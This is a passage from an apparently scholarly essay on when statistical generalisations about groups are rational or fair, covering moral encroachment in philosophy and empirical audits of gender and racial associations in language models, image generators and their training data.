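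Yet many people refuse to use base rates that involve race. Gendler describes experiments in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked participants whether insurers could charge more in riskier neighbourhoods. Most found this acceptable until they learned that the risk was correlated with the neighbourhoods' racial make-up. Gendler concludes that people who reject racism in a racially unequal society must either ignore relevant information or absorb it and work to control the associations it creates. In her view, it seems impossible to be both fully rational and equitable.

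The club story supports this conclusion less well than it first appears to. Basu's *Radical Moral Encroachment* gives a version with 500 guests, 5 of them Black, and 50 staff, all Black. A Black man at this club has a 91 per cent chance (50 in 55) of being on the staff. But Franklin recalled that all the attendants wore uniforms, and he was not wearing one. Even if one of the 50 staff had been out of uniform that evening, only one of the six Black men without uniforms would have been on the staff, a chance of 17 per cent. The woman used the group figure and ignored better evidence about the man in front of her, like the manager who treats a high-scoring applicant as a 50. Basu rules out this explanation by putting guests and staff in the same formal dress.

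Some critics also think people can escape the mental burden. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017) argues that people absorb discriminatory information from their surroundings but that not all of it becomes active, so they can arrange their immediate environment to keep it dormant. That may spare them the effort of suppressing associations, but it does not settle whether they should use the information when it is relevant. Gendler herself allows that an insurer might consider the racial correlation and then deliberately set it aside to spread risk fairly in an unequal society.

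### How far a statistic extends

In *Beyond accuracy*, Munton (2019) distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its projectability, meaning whether a person can properly extend it to cases not yet observed. She argues that a statistical belief, such as one about a group, comes with unstated assumptions about when the statistic would hold, and that these assumptions can be wrong even when the statistic is accurate.

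Two managers might both know that applicants from the poor district average 50. One thinks the figure reflects a shortage of training places, and expects it to rise if the district opens more. The other thinks it shows what people from that district are like, and expects it to stay the same however the schools change, even for families who move away. Both are right about today's average, but only the second manager is likely to misjudge a newcomer or a later generation. Munton holds that the same flaw affects morally neutral statistics, so people who disagree about morality can still use her account.

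Many political arguments also involve projection. *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds* (2023) divides the usual arguments for racial profiling and for affirmative action into the same stages: a statistic about the past, a projection into the future, and a value judgement about what to do. People tend to argue about the value judgement and take the projection for granted.

A projection can also help to make itself true. Arrow noted that if employers expect little from a group, its members gain less from training and may train less. The employers' expectation is then accurate partly because they act on it. A model fitted to their records would find a reliable pattern, but the records may not show that the pattern depends on the employers' behaviour.

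Munton's account does not cover a person who understands exactly why a statistic holds and applies it only where it does. Basu gives the example of Nathaniel, a visitor from the North who counts the staff at Southern clubs and records every Black man he sees, including Franklin, as an attendant. Basu thinks Nathaniel wrongs the men he counts, even if he reasons correctly that racism has kept Black men out of the membership. In *The wrongs of racist beliefs* (2018), she calls this the challenge of the "supposedly rational racist", whose objectionable beliefs may be supported by good evidence because the world is unjust.

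### Moral stakes and the evidence a belief needs

Basu's answer is a form of moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations help determine how much evidence a belief needs. She starts from a condition most philosophers could accept. A belief p is justified by evidence E only if

P(p | E) ≥ t,

where t is some threshold. Nothing in the evidence itself says where t should lie. A waiter who is "pretty sure" that a dish contains no nuts has said enough for a diner who merely dislikes them, but not for one with a fatal allergy. Basu argues that a history of exclusion raises t in a similar way. When people have long treated Black men as servants, believing that a particular Black man is a servant risks wronging him, so 91 per cent may be too little, although a 90 per cent chance of rain is enough to believe that it will rain. She also holds that the belief can wrong him even if it is true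 and nobody acts on it.

The threshold does not fully explain Basu's own judgement about the club. She says that the moral resistance to the belief remains however strong the statistics become. With 5,000 Black staff and 5 Black guests, the probability that a Black person there is on the staff would be 99.9 per cent, which would pass any threshold short of near-certainty. If the belief is still wrong then, the objection must be to something other than the amount of evidence, such as judging a man by his race at all. Besides a higher threshold, Basu does ask believers to be sensitive to the injustice that produced the evidence. She leaves a full account of that sensitivity for later work, and acknowledges the worry that taking special care only around disadvantaged groups may add to the wrong.

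Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, gives a more precise account of when a person may accept a claim, meaning take it for granted and stop considering that it might be false. On her view, a person may accept a claim on statistical evidence only if the best thing for them to do would be the same if they were certain of it. With Basu's numbers, handing over the ticket at once saves a little time in 50 cases out of 55 and insults a guest in the other 5. It is the best choice only if the harm of each insult is less than ten times the value of the time saved in each of the 50 cases.

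Many people draw the same inference about the same men, so a mistake that might seem minor on its own is repeated. Bolinger argues that the repeated mistakes limit those men's opportunities to show authority and status, and that each person who relies on the stereotype contributes to the larger harm. This explains why race differs from an equally reliable but idiosyncratic clue. It also explains why acceptance is sometimes harmless. A bored guest who walks towards a man he takes for an attendant does no wrong if he knows he will see whether the man has a name plate before speaking to him. A woman who hands her coat check to Franklin at a Halloween party also does no wrong if he has come dressed in a staff uniform, since he chose to send that signal.

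Some evidence can justify accepting a claim even when the stakes are high, but Bolinger denies that probability alone makes evidence strong enough. A court should not find a company liable for a bus accident just because it owns 90 per cent of the town's buses. The court may do so on the word of an eyewitness who is right 80 per cent of the time, although that probability is lower. A court that relied on the ownership figure would blame the same company for every unexplained accident, while the eyewitness's errors would not all fall on one party.

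Evidentialists reply that only evidence bears on what a person should believe. Journal Entries' *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020) presents Gardiner's version, in which racist beliefs are irrational because the evidence doesn't support them or because people have made statistical errors, not because the beliefs are immoral. The calculation about uniforms illustrates such an error. Basu's club is harder for Gardiner, because the clothing there gives no clue. An evidentialist can still say that a guest should think it 91 per cent likely that the man is on the staff, without believing it outright. Whether to hand him a ticket would then be a separate, moral question.

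Keeping these two questions apart is convenient when a predictive model reports a probability and someone else makes the decision, but many systems make the decision themselves. A classifier that always chooses the likelier label would label all 55 Black men at Basu's club as staff. It would be right in 91 per cent of cases but would misclassify every Black guest. The choice of cut-off therefore has moral consequences even if the probabilities are accurate and Gardiner is right about belief.

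Gabbrielle Johnson (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias*, argues that bias in people and in algorithms shares a structure that makes it hard to remove. The bias can emerge from ordinary sorting by similarity, without the person or program storing an explicit generalisation about a group. Forbidding the use of race or gender fails for the same reason as deleting the gender column from the hiring records. Discouraging the use of correlated attributes as well may make judgements less accurate, and Johnson concludes that no purely technical method can determine how much accuracy to give up.

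### Testing whether models know when groups differ

Most fairness tests for language models avoid this problem by counting any difference in treatment as bias. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests and judged that 32 reward models for ignoring group differences. The researchers object that fair treatment sometimes requires recognising a difference. For example, American law has applied the military draft to men but not women, and an employer with a rule against headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

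Wang and colleagues separate descriptive, normative and correlation tests. Descriptive tests contain questions about facts, and normative tests contain questions about what should happen according to a stated value. The researchers exclude correlation tests from their own set because these do not specify a right answer. A model asked to complete "The woman worked as", for example, is not told whether its answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

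Their set contains four descriptive and four normative tests, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of the questions the right answer singles out one of two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Let A be the number of questions in the first half for which the model picks the right group, and W the number in the second half for which it wrongly picks either group. The two scores are

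difference awareness = A/1,000 and contextual awareness = A/(A + W).

A model that guesses at random scores about one third on both difference awareness and contextual awareness. A model that always singles out a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 1 on the first but only 0.5 on the second. Both scores are needed because a model can raise its difference awareness by always singling out a group.

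Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024, and newer models have since overtaken them all. Google's Gemma 2 9B and OpenAI's GPT-4o did best on two popular older tests, scoring at least 0.95, but seldom exceeded 0.75 on the new tests. Models that did better on a general knowledge test also had higher contextual awareness, but not higher difference awareness.

The researchers then added instructions meant to reduce bias, such as a request to avoid stereotypes. In three of the larger models, these instructions lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, most of all on the normative tests. They also made some factual answers wrong. For example, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. The exception was a test about religious persecution and asylum, possibly because the instruction made models less likely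 to refuse asylum to both groups. Prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences raised difference awareness on the normative tests but generally lowered contextual awareness.

A low score on a normative test may reflect a disagreement about values, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. One test asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans into an occupation, and its answer key is based on the assumption that affirmative action is needed to correct past discrimination. Questions whose right answer favours one group concern jobs that pay more than 1.25 times the median wage, while those whose right answer is equal treatment concern jobs that pay less than 0.85 times the median. A model could therefore tell the two halves of the test apart by pay, without knowing who is underrepresented. In another test, one half consists of offensive phrases about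 groups and the other of mostly harmless biographical sentences, so a model could tell those halves apart just by recognising offensive language. Tests for spurious correlation are designed to detect such collection artefacts.

The scores also depend heavily on wording. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports results for Gemma 2 9B under 22 prompt combinations, averaged over repeated runs so that random variation in the answers would not explain the differences.

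| Test | Type | What the questions ask | Lowest and highest difference awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | Descriptive | Which country has the larger share of a faith | 0.17 to 0.41 |
| Occupation | Descriptive | Which group is overrepresented in a job | 0.14 to 0.71 |
| Law | Descriptive | When US law allows different treatment | 0.22 to 0.34 |
| Asylum | Descriptive | Which religious group has the better claim | 0.21 to 0.58 |
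| Assumptions | Normative | Which assumption about a person is more harmful | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Phrases | Normative | Which phrase is more harmful | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Recruitment | Normative | Which group needs a greater hiring effort | 0.02 to 0.83 |
| Culture | Normative | Who should avoid a cultural practice | 0.18 to 0.65 |

On the recruitment test, the same model appears almost insensitive to group differences with one prompt and fairly sensitive to them with another, so a single score is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

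Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. They asked ten models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether a situation called for different treatment before answering. On the four normative tests, this two-step method produced higher difference awareness than simpler prompts, and than a prompt with worked examples from the same test, in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and test.

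The researchers also looked inside seven of the models for evidence of a default towards equal treatment. They identified some internal units that responded more strongly when the model was told that equal treatment was right, and others that did so when it was told that different treatment was right. In six of the models, the equal-treatment units were the more active group in over 70 per cent of situations under ordinary prompting. This fits the idea of a default, but it does not show that the models can judge when to depart from it.

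The first-step results give reason to doubt that they can. Different treatment was right in exactly half of the questions, but Llama 3 8B chose it in at least 98.9 per cent of them on every test. Choosing it so often can raise difference awareness without improving judgement. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, chose different treatment in 98.9 per cent of the questions about harmful phrases and 0.05 per cent of those about cultural practices. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the models' first-step decisions with correct ones, and then with incorrect ones. The final answers changed as expected on the recruitment and culture tests, but hardly changed on the two tests about harmful assumptions and phrases, even when the models were given the correct decision about whether to treat groups differently.

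## Comparing a model's associations with official statistics

Researchers check whether a model's association is an accurate generalisation by measuring its strength and comparing it with official statistics. Most of this work concerns women's share of different jobs, because governments publish those figures regularly. The usual American source is a household survey from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which also covers several racial and ethnic groups.

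### Associations between words

Early comparisons used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Programs such as GloVe calculate them from which words appear near one another in a large body of text, so words in similar contexts get similar vectors. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

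Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, used GloVe vectors from 840 billion tokens of web text. To score an occupation, they compared its vector with those of eight female words, such as "she" and "sister", and eight male words, such as "he" and "brother":

score = (average cosine with female words − average cosine with male words) / standard deviation of all sixteen cosines.

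Suppose, with invented figures, that "nurse" has an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with the female words and 0.28 with the male words, and that the standard deviation is 0.08. Dividing the difference of 0.12 by the standard deviation gives a score of 1.5, which is a strong lean towards women.

A similar test compares two sets of words and gives an effect size of at most 2. Flower names were closer to pleasant words than insect names were, with an effect size of 1.50. First names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words than those common among Black Americans, with an effect size of 1.41. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues call the first result morally neutral and the second problematic. They call a third kind of association veridical, meaning true to the facts. The scores of 50 occupations correlated at 0.90 with women's share of those jobs in 2015, and the scores of 50 first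 names used by both sexes correlated at 0.84 with women's share of people with those names in the 1990 census.

The scores alone do not distinguish these kinds of association. The effect for people's names was almost as large as the effect for flowers, and calling it problematic required a moral judgement from outside the data. The occupation associations counted as veridical only because the researchers had government figures to compare them with. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argue that prejudice can be identified only by its harmful consequences, so no algorithm can remove it without knowledge of the society concerned.

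A high correlation is also weak evidence that a model's percentages are accurate. If a model halved women's share of every job, its figures would still correlate perfectly with the official ones. Word-vector scores are not percentages, so comparing them with official figures cannot directly show this kind of error.

### A century of text

*Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison back to 1910. It used a separate set of word vectors for each decade of American text to measure whether each occupation was closer to words for women or words for men, then compared the results with census figures for the same decade.

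The associations and the official statistics were related in every decade, although sometimes weakly. The proportion of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for (r²) was as low as 0.123 for the historical vectors and reached 0.499 for the Google News vectors, which were compared with 2015 figures. In every decade of the historical vectors, occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to the male words, but this offset was close to zero in the Google News vectors.

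Between the 1950s and the 1990s, the vectors for occupations moved closer, on average, to those for female words as more women entered these jobs. Many other things changed over the same decades, so the trend alone is weak evidence that the vectors reflected employment, and the comparisons between jobs within one decade are better evidence.

Garg and colleagues also tested whether stereotypes could explain the cases where the word vectors and the official figures disagreed. Online workers had rated how stereotypically male or female each job seemed. The researchers used women's actual share of each job to predict its word-vector association and, separately, its human rating. The errors in the two predictions had a correlation of 0.81. When people rated a job as more female than women's share of it predicted, its word-vector association with women was usually stronger than predicted too. An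 association can therefore reflect both a real statistic and a stereotype that exaggerates it.

Many associations have no official statistic to check them against. In the vectors for 1910, the adjectives most closely linked to Asian surnames, compared with white ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". Garg and colleagues instead checked such associations against old surveys of stereotypes, including one that asked Princeton students about Chinese people in 1933 and again in 1969. Changes in the students' answers accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation in how the associations changed. This match is evidence that the text recorded the prejudices of its time, not that those prejudices were true.

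### Counting the people a model invents

When a model can write about people, researchers can count the people it describes and compare the percentages directly with official statistics. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked four models for profiles of workers in 41 American occupations. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 from China and Mistral-medium from France. Newer models have since overtaken all four. Each profile, or persona, included a name, gender, ethnicity, salary and short biography. The prompt did not ask for a balanced mix.

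The researchers generated 10,000 personas per occupation from each model except DeepSeek, for which they generated 1,000 per occupation. They report a total of over 1.5 million, although these numbers add up to about 1.27 million. They compared the personas with BLS figures for 2023.

Most models gave nearly everyone in an occupation the same gender. In the median occupation, the more common gender made up 100 per cent of the personas from DeepSeek and Mistral, 99 per cent from GPT-4 and 89 per cent from Gemini. As with the hiring model at the invented firm, always picking the more likely option amplifies a skew even if the model has learned the correct proportion.

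In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, however, most of the personas belonged to the gender that is in the minority in the real job. In 20 of these 27, most of the personas were women. Women made up 23 per cent of American chefs, but every model made most of its chefs women. Gemini made 78 per cent of its engineers women, compared with 15 per cent in the workforce. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that attempts to make models more diverse have overcorrected in some cases.

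### Shift and exaggeration

Van der Linden and colleagues divide such errors into two parts. A shift overstates or understates a group's share across occupations generally. Exaggeration overstates the share of women in mostly female jobs and the share of men in mostly male jobs.

The calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is a share between 0 and 1. Log-odds are zero for a share of one half, and they never produce a share below 0 or above 100 per cent. A simple equation for the two errors is

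log-odds(model's share) = α + β × [log-odds(official share) − log-odds(0.36)].

The median occupation in the audit was about 36 per cent women. The intercept, α, sets the model's share for that occupation and so captures the shift, while the slope, β, captures exaggeration. If β is 1, the model moves every occupation by the same amount in log-odds. A higher β also pushes occupations towards the extremes. For example, an α of −0.85 lowers the median occupation's share from 36 per cent to 29.9 per cent. If β is also 2, 10 per cent becomes about 2 per cent and 90 per cent becomes about 99 per cent.

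The audit used a slightly different equation, with the official share x in place of its log-odds. For women, with all four models combined, the result was

log-odds(share in the personas) = −0.85 + 13.26 × (x − 0.36).

| Official share of women | Slope of 1 | Slope of 2 | Audit's equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 36% | 29.9% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| 50% | 43.2% | 57.5% | 73.2% |
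| 90% | 87.2% | 99.1% | 99.8% |

The 13.26 is on a different scale from the slopes of 1 and 2. In the audit's form of the equation, an accurate model would have a slope of roughly 5. Van der Linden and colleagues convert their result into a deviation of 0.17 from an accurate slope and call the exaggeration small. But in their equation, the share of women in the personas rises 2.8 times as fast as the official share near the median occupation.

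Exaggeration also affects how to interpret the shift. By this equation, the model under-represents women in an occupation that is 36 per cent women but over-represents them in one that is 50 per cent women. The exaggeration and the shift cancel at about 39 per cent. This helps explain why the audit found women 6.1 percentage points below their official share at the median occupation but modestly over-represented on average.

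Combining the models also hides a difference between them. At the median occupation, women were 7 to 11 points above their official share in GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek, but 7.6 points below it in Gemini. Gemini's shortfall depends on the statistical method. The main analysis gives less weight to occupations that fit the overall pattern badly. For Gemini, an ordinary regression in the appendix puts women about 1.4 points above their official share and gives a slope of 4.7, close to that of an accurate model. The other three models still exaggerate gender differences under the ordinary regression, so the finding of exaggeration is more secure than the finding of a shift in women's share.

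The results for race were more extreme. These figures, calculated from the audit's equations, are for the occupation with the median official share of each group.

| Group | Official share | Share in personas |
|---|---|---|
| White | 78.6% | 46.5% |
| Hispanic | 18.3% | 27.7% |
| Black | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Asian | 4.4% | 7.8% |

In the models' output, Black workers were almost absent from most occupations and appeared mainly in a few, such as security guard and bus driver. The models exaggerated differences between occupations for the other three groups. Gemini's overall racial mix was more varied than the other models', but 99.9 per cent of its housekeepers were Hispanic.

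Averaged over all occupations, white workers were 31 points below their official share and Black workers 9 points below, while Hispanic workers were 17 points above and Asian workers 12 points above. Part of the white shortfall comes from how the two sources label people. The BLS can count one worker as both Hispanic and white, but the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1 per cent of their personas. A model that described a real workforce perfectly but labelled its Hispanic members only "Hispanic" would still show a white share below the official one. The four average differences add up to −11 points instead of zero, which suggests that labelling could account for perhaps a third of the white shortfall, but it cannot explain why the models produced so few Black workers.

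### What models answer and what they write

A model that invents only male electricians may still give the correct proportion of men in the trade when asked. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, tested this difference in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Official figures are scarce in some of these countries, so they first surveyed 695 people about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. The answers ranged from "almost always done by men" to "almost always done by women".

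For 12 occupations, the Americans' answers had a correlation of 0.95 with BLS figures, although only 30 Americans took part. The researchers then asked eight language models the same questions. They also asked the models for scripts and other media about a person doing each job or task, without mentioning gender, and recorded the main character's gender.

When asked directly, the five general-purpose models largely agreed with the people surveyed in each country, with an average correlation of 0.81. Across the 22 roles, their answers put men at 44 per cent on average, by the researchers' rough conversion into percentages, but 66 per cent of the characters in their scripts were men. For cooking, the figure was 16 per cent in the answers and 79 per cent in the scripts. Studies of human-made film and television find that about 75 per cent of characters are men, so the scripts were closer to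 those media than to the models' own answers.

This is good evidence that the main problem is not ignorance of who does these jobs. But a question about who usually cooks is about a whole population, while a script needs one main character. A model could have learned the correct proportions and still choose the same kind of lead every time.

The shift towards men also depended on language. With prompts in English, it was small and not statistically significant for the three countries outside the United States. It was four to six times as large when the prompts were in Hindi for India or Yoruba for Nigeria, and about twice as large when they were in Swahili for Kenya. Prompts in Hausa, another Nigerian language, showed no shift. Testing these models only in English would have missed most of the problem for many of the people likely to use them.

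Other writing tasks produce the opposite skew. For *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 write short biographical stories about workers in 15 occupations. Women made up a larger share of workers in the stories than in BLS figures for 2025, except in the most male-dominated jobs.

The skew towards women grew at each stage of post-training. The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's odds after the first stage and 3.14 times after the last. If the base model made half its characters women, the final model would make about 76 per cent women. Part of the first increase could come from the prompts, since the base model got an opening to continue and the later versions got instructions. The later versions all got the same instructions, so prompt wording does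 not explain the further increases. The base model's stereotypes about which jobs are more female persisted at every stage, alongside the added shift towards women.

Kazemi and colleagues attribute the conflict with studies like this one to differences in the roles, countries and languages tested, and in how researchers identify a character's gender. The type of writing probably matters too, because a model asked for a film script may follow the conventions of film. A skew in one kind of output is poor evidence of what a model would write in another, or of how it would answer a direct question.

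Telling models to correct their defaults did not work reliably. When Kazemi and colleagues told them to include balanced representation across genders, nearly all the models overrepresented women. For GPT-5.1, the correlation between its scripts and the local survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22. Asking models to match the country's real demographics avoided this problem but did not reliably improve the match. GPT-5.1 could often state the local pattern when asked, but it did not apply that knowledge when told to.

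### Pictures of workers

Image generators show a more consistent skew towards men. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) made 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, which is openly available. A program classified 76.4 per cent of the people as men. Each version's average share of women was between 20 and 31 percentage points below the official figure. The skew grew from the first version to the third, then shrank in the fourth.

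These results reflect mainly a shift towards men, strong enough to reverse the majority in some jobs. In pictures of mostly female jobs, 57.6 per cent of the people were men. Hair stylists are 92 per cent women, but the third version drew women only 31 per cent of the time. Exaggeration alone cannot explain this, because it would make mostly female jobs even more female.

Contreras (2025) concludes in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* that commercial image generators amplify occupational stereotypes. His figures also point mostly to a shift.

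| Type of job | Men in the US workforce | Men in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Neither | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

If the models had only exaggerated stereotypes, the last row would show fewer men than the workforce has. The difference between stereotypically male and female jobs grew only from 64 to about 71 points. Men made up 73.3 per cent of the people drawn by Recraft V3 but 46.7 per cent of those drawn by Runway's Gen-4, so a strong overall skew towards men is avoidable. Contreras works for the company that sells the testing software, which is a reason for other researchers to repeat the study.

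A similar default appears when models interpret pictures. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four models 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, with no visible face or other clear sign of the worker's gender. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three models almost always used gender-neutral language, and the fourth, LLaVA, usually did. The researchers then told the models to guess whether the person was male or female.

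| Occupation | Women in US workforce, 2025 | "Male" guesses, lowest and highest of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7% | 100% |
| Scientist | 49.4% | 88–98% |
| Librarian | 84.9% | 52–78% |
| Maid or cleaner | 86.4% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88–97% |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 40–73% |
| Make-up artist | 98.0% | 12–40% |

Someone who knew only a person's job and the official figures would guess "female" for every hairdresser, but none of the models guessed "female" for more than 12 per cent of hairdressers. None made the opposite error for any mostly male job.

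Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of the pictures with those of male and female words to see whether the models had failed to associate these jobs with women. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the representations were closer to the female words in the middle layers of the network, but this difference shrank or reversed before the output. When the models processed only the written names of mostly female jobs, the association with women grew stronger in the later layers. The models had therefore learned an association that fits the workforce, but their guesses about pictures often went against it.

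Another AI system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, generated the test pictures, so some figures could have had subtly male outlines that the human checker missed. The researchers repeated the test with real photographs and found similar results, though only for construction workers and nurses.

### Choosing the right figure

All of these comparisons depend on the reference statistics, and the right figure is not always obvious. The people surveyed by Kazemi and colleagues said that secretaries are mostly women in the United States and mostly men in India, so "Secretaries are usually women" may be accurate for the United States but not for India. The year also matters, though less over short periods. Women made up 23 per cent of American chefs in the 2023 figures and 26.4 per cent in the 2025 figures. A model that learned from older text could match the workforce of an earlier year but look biased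 when compared with current figures.

Official figures can also be wrong. In India, the survey answers had a correlation of only 0.42 with government statistics across all 12 occupations, but 0.89 for five formal jobs such as doctor and teacher. Most of the disagreement was over informal work, where labour surveys tend to undercount women. A model that matches the official figures for informal jobs could therefore be less accurate than one that doesn't.

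Job categories are another source of error. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had vectors only for single words, so they had to reduce titles such as "chemical engineer" to "engineer". Gupta and Brown asked for pictures of a "cleaner", which could mean a janitor or building cleaner (29 per cent women) or a maid or housekeeping cleaner (89 per cent women). They used a weighted average of 46 per cent. The models drew women 8 to 20 per cent of the time, which is too low by any of these figures, but the size of the error depends on which figure is used. "Scientist" similarly covers physicists, about 20 per cent of whom are women, and psychologists, about 75 per cent.

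Researchers disagree about which official figures exist. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that the image generator Midjourney drew women for 11 of 67 occupations, and that seven of those 11 are mostly female in BLS data. It lists three others, including florist, as having no published figure, but Gupta and Brown use 65 per cent for the share of florists who are women, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues use 66 per cent. Contreras had four language models look up the labour statistics for his study and took the median of their answers, which is a weak basis for testing whether AI models reflect the facts.

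Results also vary with the wording of the prompt, although chance can produce similar variation. Gupta and Brown used five phrasings for each job and found that the share of men typically had a standard deviation of 10 to 13 percentage points across phrasings. But they made only 20 pictures per phrasing. With samples that small, the standard deviation would be about 11 points even if the model drew men half the time whatever the wording. More pictures per phrasing would separate the effect of wording from chance.

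Even a close match with the right figure does not show how the model learned the association. Stereotypes match official statistics for many jobs, so a model that links nurses with women could have learned the link from either. Jobs where the two differ are more informative. Nearly half of American scientists are women, but 82 to 99 per cent of the scientists drawn by the Stable Diffusion models were men. Finding the source of such a skew requires looking at the training data.

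An association that matches official statistics can still be unfair to act on, as the Cosmos Club case illustrates. In the persona audit, three of the four models gave male and female software developers identical salaries, although according to the BLS the men earn about $14,000 a year more. A model that reproduced this gap would match the official figures better, but an employer who used it to set starting salaries would pass the gap on to new employees.

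## Counting patterns in the training data

When a model's associations differ from official statistics, the difference may come from the training data or from the training process. Researchers with access to the data can look for the pattern there with a data audit.

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model usually describes nurses as women. She starts by searching the corpus, the body of text the model learned from, for documents that contain "nurse". Next she counts co-occurrences, which are cases where two words appear close together, such as "nurse" and "she" in one sentence. If the data is labeled, she also checks which people or programs labeled it and what instructions they had. Finally, she measures the same association in the model's output and compares it with the corpus.

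Counting duplicates can change the result. Suppose 1,000 sentences contain "nurse" and a gendered word, and that the word is female in 700 of them. If 500 of those 700 sentences are copies of one line from a hospital newsletter, removing the duplicates leaves 201 female sentences and 300 male ones, so the female share falls from 70 to about 40 per cent. The 70 per cent figure is better for explaining a model that trained on all the copies, and the 40 per cent figure is better for describing how different writers portray nurses.

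Co-occurrence is also a rough guide to meaning. "The nurse told him to rest" counts as a male sentence, whatever the nurse's gender.

### What open corpora make possible

Searching trillions of words used to require custom software for each corpus. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) presented a shared set of tools, WIMBD, in *What's In My Big Data?* and applied it to ten open corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. WIMBD's search function uses an index that lists the documents containing each word, much as a book's index lists pages. Its counting function splits a corpus among many processors and adds up their results.

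Some items, such as sequences of ten words, come in too many different forms to hold all their counts in memory. For these, WIMBD converts each sequence into a short code and counts the codes. Two sequences occasionally get the same code, which makes the count slightly wrong, but a larger table of codes reduces the error.

About half the documents in RedPajama, a large text corpus, were duplicates, as were about half the captions in LAION-2B-en, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. Around 6 per cent of the LAION entries came from a single address belonging to Shopify, which hosts online shops. A pattern in such data may therefore reflect how shops photograph and describe their products more than how people usually portray the world.

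Other tools look for a particular text. *FindMyText* (2026) describes a program that reduces documents to short numerical fingerprints and checks how much of a given text occurs in a corpus. The program searched more than 171 million web texts in about 0.4 seconds. A researcher could use it to check whether the data contains a close match for a stereotyped passage in a model's output, though a match would not prove that the model learned the stereotype from that passage.

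Counting patterns requires access to the training data. Elazar and colleagues note that the developers of GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 revealed little about the sources, size or contents of their training sets. Outsiders can measure the output of such closed models but cannot compare it with the training data. Even an open corpus may only approximate the data a model was trained on. RedPajama, for example, is a public reconstruction of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA models.

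### Occupations in Dolma and OLMo 7B

The Allen Institute for AI published OLMo 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, along with Dolma, the corpus of about three trillion tokens it learned from. This allowed Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) to carry out an end-to-end audit in *How Far Can Bias Go?*. They used WIMBD to retrieve a sample of 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations, split the documents into sentences, and counted male words such as "he" and "uncle" and their female equivalents in the sentences that named the occupation.

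Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8 per cent. For most occupations, women's share in the text was also below the official American figure, so the text both reflected the segregation of the workforce by gender and under-represented women.

The researchers then had the model write about each occupation. The base model continued openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber", while two later versions answered requests to describe a worker. The three versions produced over three million texts, using 23 prompts, four sampling methods and 50 repetitions. The researchers kept only those in which all the gendered words belonged to one gender.

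They subtracted women's percentage in the data from women's percentage in the output and averaged the differences. The table gives these averages in percentage points for all the occupations and for some groups of them.

| Occupations | Base model | After imitating worked examples | After training on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Healthcare practitioners | −12.6 | +19.1 | +37.0 |
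| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| All 220 | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

Thaler and colleagues call a negative result "de-amplification", and write that the base model "de-amplifies women". This means that women's share is lower in the output than in the data, though the term can be misread as a reduction in bias. In an occupation that is already mostly male, a lower share makes the skew stronger. If women's share of homemakers fell from 85 to 75 per cent, the result would also be negative, but the skew would be weaker. The measure captures what the previous section called a shift, but does not show whether the model exaggerates the differences between occupations.

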